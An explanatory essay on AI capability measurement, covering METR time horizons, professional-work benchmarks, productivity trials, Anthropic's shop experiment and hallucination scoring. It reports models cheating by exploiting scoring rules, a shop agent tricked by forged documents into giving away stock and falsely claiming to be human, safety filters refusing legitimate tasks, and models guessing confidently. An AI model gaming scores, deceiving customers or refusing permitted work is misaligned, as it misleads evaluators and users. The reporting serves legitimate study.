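METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol gave three different values, none of which METR considered robust. The same runs can produce such a spread if the model cheats often enough by exploiting the scoring rule, because the testers then have to choose how to count those runs. Suppose a model solves a third of the tasks of some length honestly, passes another third by cheating, and fails the rest. Its success rate is 33% if the testers count the cheating as failure, 50% if they leave those runs out, and 67% if they count them as successes.

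That choice matters a great deal for Opus 4.5 because its curve is so flat. Going from 33% to 67% multiplies the odds of success by four. If the shares were the same at every task length near the horizon, the highest value would be about 11 times the lowest, for example 33 hours instead of 3.

Counting cheating as failure is the safest choice for an employer, who wants the job done. It may still understate the model's ability, because the model might have done the task properly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting it as success measures something closer to the model's ability to get a score, which is of little use to the employer. Leaving those runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which nobody can check without rerunning the tasks.

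### The update of November 2026

By late 2026, METR badly needed harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones. It published the results of that work on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research, and analysed the results using both the time horizon and a new capability measure, the MCI.

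METR's researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says they found that progress is still exponential on tasks that a program can check. The suite had too few long tasks, and the new ones help with that, but timing people on them is expensive. Paying three professionals $100 an hour for a 100-hour task would cost $30,000 and produce one data point. The alternative is to estimate how long the task would take, as METR had already done for 26 of its 31 longest tasks in January.

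The judgement tasks produced the more surprising results. In one, a model had to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing evaluations is ordinary work for them, but it is hard to automate because a good evaluation has to measure something important, resist cheating and be neither too easy nor impossible. The researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

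Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, which is work that no program can score. A year earlier, the rating was "clearly below the bar". The improvement had not yet given METR's staff anything they could use, which is hard to reconcile with the new rating unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. For instance, a design might be competent, but METR might still learn nothing it wanted to know from it.

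Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Human graders disagree, and each can read only a limited number of designs. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long urged caution about AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

Two months earlier, METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 to examine it before release. It gave the model five tasks (METR, 2026). One had the model score conceptual arguments, and another was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, so the assessment was less independent than METR's tests of models already on sale.

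### Objections to the measure

Witkin's main complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. A program scores each one, no other people or agents are involved, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and nothing changes on its own while the agent works. METR itself listed these differences from real work when it introduced the measure. It also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks that should have been the headline result.

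METR accepts much of this. It says that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. A fix for the discount bug might pass the tests but be so badly written that the shop's programmers would refuse to merge it. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin's 30% describes models available in early 2025, so it is better evidence for his point about realism than for any claim about what agents can do now.

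He also doubts METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. By his count, the times for the 97 tasks in the middle of the original suite came from 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, and METR recruited the people mainly through its staff's professional contacts. Tasks longer than eight hours determine the best models' time horizons, but METR reported in January 2026 that it had timed people on only five of its 31 such tasks.

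Witkin also argues that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly, but the bonuses he describes largely offset this. For example, suppose someone is paid $100 an hour for a task that takes two hours on average. Finishing in one hour, faster than everyone else, earns $100 in wages, a $100 bonus for success and a $200 bonus for being fastest. Finishing in three hours earns $300 in wages and the $100 bonus for success. Both come to $400, but the faster worker has two hours left for another task, so only someone with no hope of being fastest gains by working slowly.

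An error in METR's task times would affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, all the horizons halve and the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is quite possible because METR times the short ones and mostly estimates the long ones. METR believes its times are too long for an expert who already knows the project, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

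Witkin's point about contamination is harder to answer. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of the original suite have public solutions that models may have trained on. That would raise newer models' scores in particular, because their training data is more recent. In January, METR removed or revised tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on, but these changes probably left much of the contamination problem in place.

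In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written when the Mythos result appeared in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to the low 50% success threshold. He argues that the chart doesn't measure reliability, and that reliability is the central weakness of these systems. He adds that the suite covers only software work, and that engineers oversee projects lasting months or years. He says the chart can't predict, for example, whether a system could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

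METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a stricter standard would give shorter horizons but similar growth. The results for late 2025 don't fit that claim well. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original suite doubled, while the 80% horizon went from 25 minutes to 27. But Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the 80% horizon had reached about four hours by early 2026, with Mythos Preview. Even allowing for the change of suite, that rise is too large to dismiss. Marcus is right that a four-hour horizon at 80% is still far from dependable, and METR has no evidence about horizons at 99%.

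### Success on OpenAI's own research

Tasks that people give an agent in the course of their work avoid most of these objections. Nobody designed them to be easy to score, and it is often unclear what the person wanted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete such tasks for its own researchers without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

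OpenAI itself estimated that its agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs. Half a year earlier, that spring, Mythos Preview already had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks.

METR's formula gives a rough idea of the corresponding horizons. If the typical lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range), a curve through both points has these values:

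| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 130 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The exact minutes mean little, because only the 130-minute value falls within the two-to-eight-hour range that the groups cover, and the 80% values are far below it. Still, the agents got better at long jobs much faster than they became dependable on short ones, a pattern similar to the one between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

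Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, so no single time horizon describes what these agents can do. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one, and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian site ixbt.com gives 29% for creating environments for training and testing models, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That last figure is consistent with METR's experience of AI-designed evaluations.

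OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if the researchers became more ambitious, for instance by handing over vaguer jobs of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent. A fixed set of tasks like METR's doesn't have this problem.

Naam, a technology writer, uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks set by researchers and for tools that failed. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than his figure for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project's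 2025 forecast, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for people new to a project. Naam reports an estimate that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times as fast, and dividing by ten would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The extrapolations estimate a model's 80% horizon from its score on a general index such as the ECI, assuming that the horizon doubles with about every five points, as it did for the models METR had tested. Some of the remaining gap may come from that assumption rather than from METR's tasks.

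A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts by less than two years, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points by the same rule, and progress is 14 points a year. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. The rough values for March and October also suggest this, but they cover seven months at one company, with a changing mix of tasks. In the same data, the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's chart predicts.

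## Can they do paid work?

OpenAI's researchers know better than most people how to use an agent, and their work is close to what the models do best. Most people do other kinds of work, such as preparing quotes, drawing floor plans or running a shop. Two tests published in October 2025 cover a wide range of such work, but their results seem to contradict each other. By February 2026, the best model had matched or beaten a professional on 74% of the tasks in one test and on 4% of the projects in the other.

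### Two tests of professional work

The higher score is from OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, the model takes the role of an account manager at a medical equipment company and has to prepare a quote in Excel from a price list, following standards it must look up on the web.

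For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked a human's work and a model's work without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which was which, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time, so 50% on this scale means rough parity.

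The lower score comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the Upwork marketplace. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the freelancer delivered. One project, which took a person 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five product animations. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and vote on whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

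Manus, the best agent in the first round of tests, did acceptable work on six of the 240 projects. These were mostly small, and together worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had ordered an eight-minute one. The successes were mainly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

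| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | tasks written by professionals | real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
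| Best score, mid-2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The February figures come from *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by Epoch AI. OpenAI reported the 74% for its own model, and 14 points of it are ties. Artificial Analysis runs an independent version of GDPval, but it uses a model to judge other models' work against each other, so its results don't show how models compare with people.

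### Why the scores are so far apart

On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Length therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference between the two benchmarks, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long on average and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. Models still can't transcribe music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The time horizon is therefore a poor measure for this mix of work, though it works fairly well for software tasks.

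A third test also suggests that task length doesn't explain how well models perform. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. Mercor deliberately made the tasks harder for models and put irrelevant files in the folders, so an agent had to find the right client's documents first.

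Missing information can't explain the gap between the two larger tests. As Brand and Burnham point out, both supply everything the worker needs.

GDPval's standard of acceptance is also stricter than its higher score suggests, because a model can produce work that a client would have accepted and still lose the comparison. When other experts re-examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they judged about 29% of its deliverables bad or catastrophic and preferred its version to the human's in 23% of cases. The rest, about half, were acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so if the sample was typical, only about 18% of all its work was unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). The Remote Labor Index also requires work as good as the professional's, and GPT-5 met that standard on less than 2% of the index's projects.

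The remaining difference is the kind of work. Nearly everything in the Remote Labor Index has to look or sound right, and models are poor at checking that. Even in GDPval's office documents, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert each page to an image and look at it. The squares then disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points, but 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%. A model has many more chances to make mistakes it doesn't detect in an architect's rendering or a product animation.

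The first agents also had only one hour per project, however long it had taken the freelancer, and little of the relevant software was already installed. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. Claude Fable 5 then passed on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and a better harness. Fable also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two, because its tokens cost more.

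### Who can judge the work?

The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other 94% of the time, but almost every project failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree just as often, so comparing this figure with the 71% for GDPval's experts is misleading. Agreement will be more informative as the pass rate rises, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex.

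A model can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it was far too lenient on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign shows why. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was bare and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which AI agents are bad at.

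An employer has the same problem, because someone has to check the work before using it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time that an expert needs when trying a model once and redoing the task if the result isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *H* the time the expert would need alone, and *w* the model's win rate. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, taking 4 or 5 minutes, and won 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 11% less than working alone. The expert breaks even at a win rate of about 28%, so with GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have lost time.

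If we use GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, count ties as good enough and leave the other times unchanged, the total drops to about 220 minutes, a little over half the original. Most of that time is spent reviewing the model's work and redoing the failures, so a faster model would hardly help. The formula also leaves out the consequences of a serious error that the reviewer misses. About 3% of the tasks GPT-5 lost were catastrophic failures, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

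Using AI for freelance projects still looked uneconomical in mid-2026. If every attempt used Fable's full $150 limit, computing alone would cost about $950 per accepted project, while clients paid $600 on average. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the actual computing cost is lower, but the estimate also leaves out the cost of having a person pick out the roughly one in six attempts that are good enough.

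### Nearly finished work

Scores also depend on whether a model gets credit for part of a job. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned instructors' solutions to 615 questions from business-school cases into checklists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit, but it met every item on the checklist for only 49.6% of the questions. The stricter figure matters more when the analysis is for a client who relies on it and may never find out that a point is missing than when it is a draft for a manager who knows the business and can add the point. But that figure can be too harsh, since an instructor might give a good grade to an answer that missed one item.

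*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), which used human graders, found a larger shortfall. For the study, 47 experts wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, such as how to handle a works council when cutting jobs. Grading the answers took more than 4,000 hours. Claude Fable 5 answered 56.9% of the questions satisfactorily. On a subset of 33 questions, human experts gave satisfactory answers 92.4% of the time.

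The comparison favors the people who wrote the human answers, because they also wrote the questions and the checklists and so knew what the graders would look for. They rewrote each question about 30 times on average, until a smaller Claude model met no more than 60% of the checklist. All five authors work for an AI company, Sovrano AI. The study is evidence that Fable leaves out things a specialist considers essential, but it is weaker evidence that specialists in general would score above 90%.

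OSWorld, a test from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary computer programs, such as changing a browser setting or correcting a spreadsheet. The model sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. A script checks the final state of the machine, so an agent that fills in a form correctly but doesn't save it will usually get zero. People completed about 72% of the tasks. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, on a corrected version of the test, and OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims a leading position in computer use for that later model.

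The developers reported both OSWorld scores themselves, and the tasks are much shorter than a freelance project. In the original Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked by typing commands and only two when it could click on things. The difference is too small to prove much, but it fits the finding that agents struggled with work they had to inspect and correct on a screen.

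### A test of expensive work

GDPval's choice of occupations follows the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think this is a mistake. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, they argue that customers will pay for the most expensive models only where a better answer is worth a lot of money. Their test, released on 1 November 2026, therefore leaves out fields such as government and real estate. Its 206 tasks cover 11 areas, including chip design, law, biology, quantitative trading and AI research.

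Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%. With 206 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so the order of the two leaders is uncertain. OpenAI's models also gave the best results for the money at nearly every price, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowly qualified at the cheapest end. The paper describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

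Safety filters sometimes stop Astra and Fable from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. These refusals count as failures and lower the models' overall scores. The lower score is a fair measure of usefulness, because a customer doesn't get the work whether the model refuses or fails, but it is a poor measure of what the model could do without the filters. Legal and financial tasks normally earn no partial credit, which also lowers the scores.

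A score of 19.3% doesn't mean that the model can do a fifth of the work in these fields. SemiAnalysis wanted the test to leave plenty of room for future models to improve, and presents its difficulty as its main attraction. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells subscriptions to its analysis, including part of the article on these scores, and was hiring people to make GDPx "the world's best benchmark". The fourteen outside data companies that helped make the tasks may also have an interest if they sell similar material to AI developers for training.

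### Faster programmers, or more code?

None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI help. METR tried to measure it with a randomised trial, published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 real jobs from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

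The jobs took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Surveys of how much time AI saves people should therefore carry little weight unless someone also measures the time.

The slowdown applies to experts working on code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. By February 2026, newer models seemed to make programmers materially faster, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR could no longer say by how much, because some programmers refused to take part or withheld jobs that they expected AI to speed up. They didn't want to risk having to do those jobs by hand. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's jobs and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer withholds the jobs that AI speeds up, the trial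 will find no effect.

Many programmers had also begun to run several agents at once. Someone who finishes three two-hour jobs in the same two hours has tripled their output, but the time recorded for each job is still two hours. METR has been looking at other ways to measure productivity gains, such as estimating the time saved from records of what the agents did.

Faster coding also doesn't produce finished software at the same rate. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A bottleneck could explain the gap between coding and releases. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and the other tasks, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it, take as long as before. Making the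 coding 2.8 times as fast then reduces the total to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original, which allows 30% more releases. The bottleneck is less able to explain why downloads didn't keep up. Many of the extra releases may have been things few people wanted, or users may have only so much time for new software.

### A shop run by Claude

A business also has to make money over weeks while paying suppliers and dealing with customers who argue. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge.

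Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It stocked metal cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes, and for a while it told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. A shop assistant would need no specialist knowledge to avoid most of these mistakes, and would be fired within a month for making them.

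In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to better tools and fixed procedures. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. It was also a Claude model and probably had the same tendency to please customers.

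Despite the improvement, the shop lost money when its customers were hostile. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version of it in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and it bought a PlayStation and a live fish. One reporter used a forged document to convince it that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic's staff had also tried to trick the agent, but a company that puts such an agent in charge of real money will face people with more to gain from tricking it. A benchmark in which nobody argues with the model does not measure this risk.

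### From a task to a job

By early 2026, a model could often replace a professional on a well-specified office task, if someone checked the result. By mid-2026, the best model could replace a freelancer on roughly one project in six. These results don't extend to whole jobs, because both tests leave out much of what a job involves. For GDPval, OpenAI counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its work was digital, so up to 40% of the work in some of the occupations may not involve a computer. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require conversation with the client or teamwork.

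Someone also has to turn a vague need into a request. OpenAI tested how models handle less complete instructions by cutting those in GDPval to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what information it lacked. An account manager who prepares a quote for medical equipment usually knows, without being told each time, that this hospital always asks for a longer warranty, or that last year's price list is still in the folder.

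Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even models with perfect scores would change jobs more than abolish them. People would spend less time producing documents and designs and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. Some people could still lose their jobs, since a firm may need fewer workers if each can supervise more work.

Early data from the freelance market is consistent with such a shift. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was moving between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work. The budgets of AI projects also don't measure the work lost by a logo designer whose former clients now use a model instead of posting projects.

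## What do they still get wrong?

Models lose what they learned in a session when it ends, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. Even on short tasks that need no memory, they can state falsehoods with confidence, answer the same question differently on different days, follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document, or misjudge what is in a picture.

### Why a model guesses

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors first to pretraining and then to the way developers test their models.

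A base model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. It seldom makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. A model that has seen a person's birthday once or never has little basis for predicting it, yet a date is still the most natural way to finish the sentence. The proof shows that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. For facts without a pattern, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

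Post-training could fix much of this by teaching the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think ordinary tests discourage this answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

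Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 70 right on average, compared with 60 if it answers "I don't know" instead. A developer that picks the version with the best score will therefore release the one that guesses, although it makes 30 false statements on average and the other makes none.

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if

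$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold for answering is 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. In the example, guessing now earns 70 − 90 = −20 points and honesty earns 60. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Because the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely in a pub quiz and answer only when it is confident if someone asks how many people a lift can carry.

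*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, tested this idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

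Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A model can follow the rule only if it can tell when it is less than 75% sure, and these models were badly overconfident. New scoring rules therefore won't be enough unless training also improves that judgement. The experiment also can't show whether developers would change their training if the popular benchmarks changed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always decline to answer. It acknowledges that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions are impossible to answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can find nothing.

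### Knowing less but being wrong less often

One test already charges for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no web access, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* refusals, the score is

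$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The test's score runs from −100 to +100, and a model that refuses every question gets 0. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly correctly or refused to answer. This is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong.

| Model | Tested | Score | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
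|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | about −10 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 13 | 54% | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | autumn 2026 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | autumn 2026 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Any two of the published figures are enough to calculate the rest of a row. Opus 4.1 had the best score when the test came out, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would get for refusing every question. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards. It did so by answering more questions correctly, but when it lacked the answer, it was even more likely than GPT-5 to make one up. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* puts that rate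 at 88%.

Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, had the best score, 54, on the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the progress. Carbon gave a wrong answer to about one question in 20, and it lost most of its points on questions that it declined or answered only in part. Tom's Hardware took the 54 as evidence that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, which is a little harsh on Carbon.

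The criticism fits Fable 5.1 better. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave wrong answers to more than a fifth of them. If each error lost 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would give Carbon a score of about 45 and Fable a score close to zero, though Fable might have refused more often if it had been told about this penalty. A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a high score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its total was no higher than Fable's, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

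### A different answer on another day

Chatbots can get a simple factual question right one day and wrong the next. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known myths, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days, which is correct (the women's European Championship), and 2022 on others.

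On 4 August, Gemini put the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year at 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is right, but the result includes the arrivals of 1 August. A reader who saw the working could find that mistake. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, was more worried that right, wrong and outdated answers all come in the same confident tone.

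Answers vary because a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in how the computers round and group their calculations can also change the answer.

An average score hides this. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore proposed counting a task as solved only if the model succeeds in every one of *k* attempts. In their test, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and a chair, but the rules allow only one of the two, and she will take whichever saves her more money. A program then checks whether the shop's database ended up in the one correct state. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimated chance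 of *k* successes in a row is

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. With eight successes in ten trials, for instance, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of trials are both successes, so the estimate for two in a row is 62%.

Small error rates add up quickly. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8). GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded in about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt and about 25% on eight in a row. If its chance had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them. It must have handled some requests almost every time and others hardly ever, which helps a shop that can find out which requests it handles reliably.

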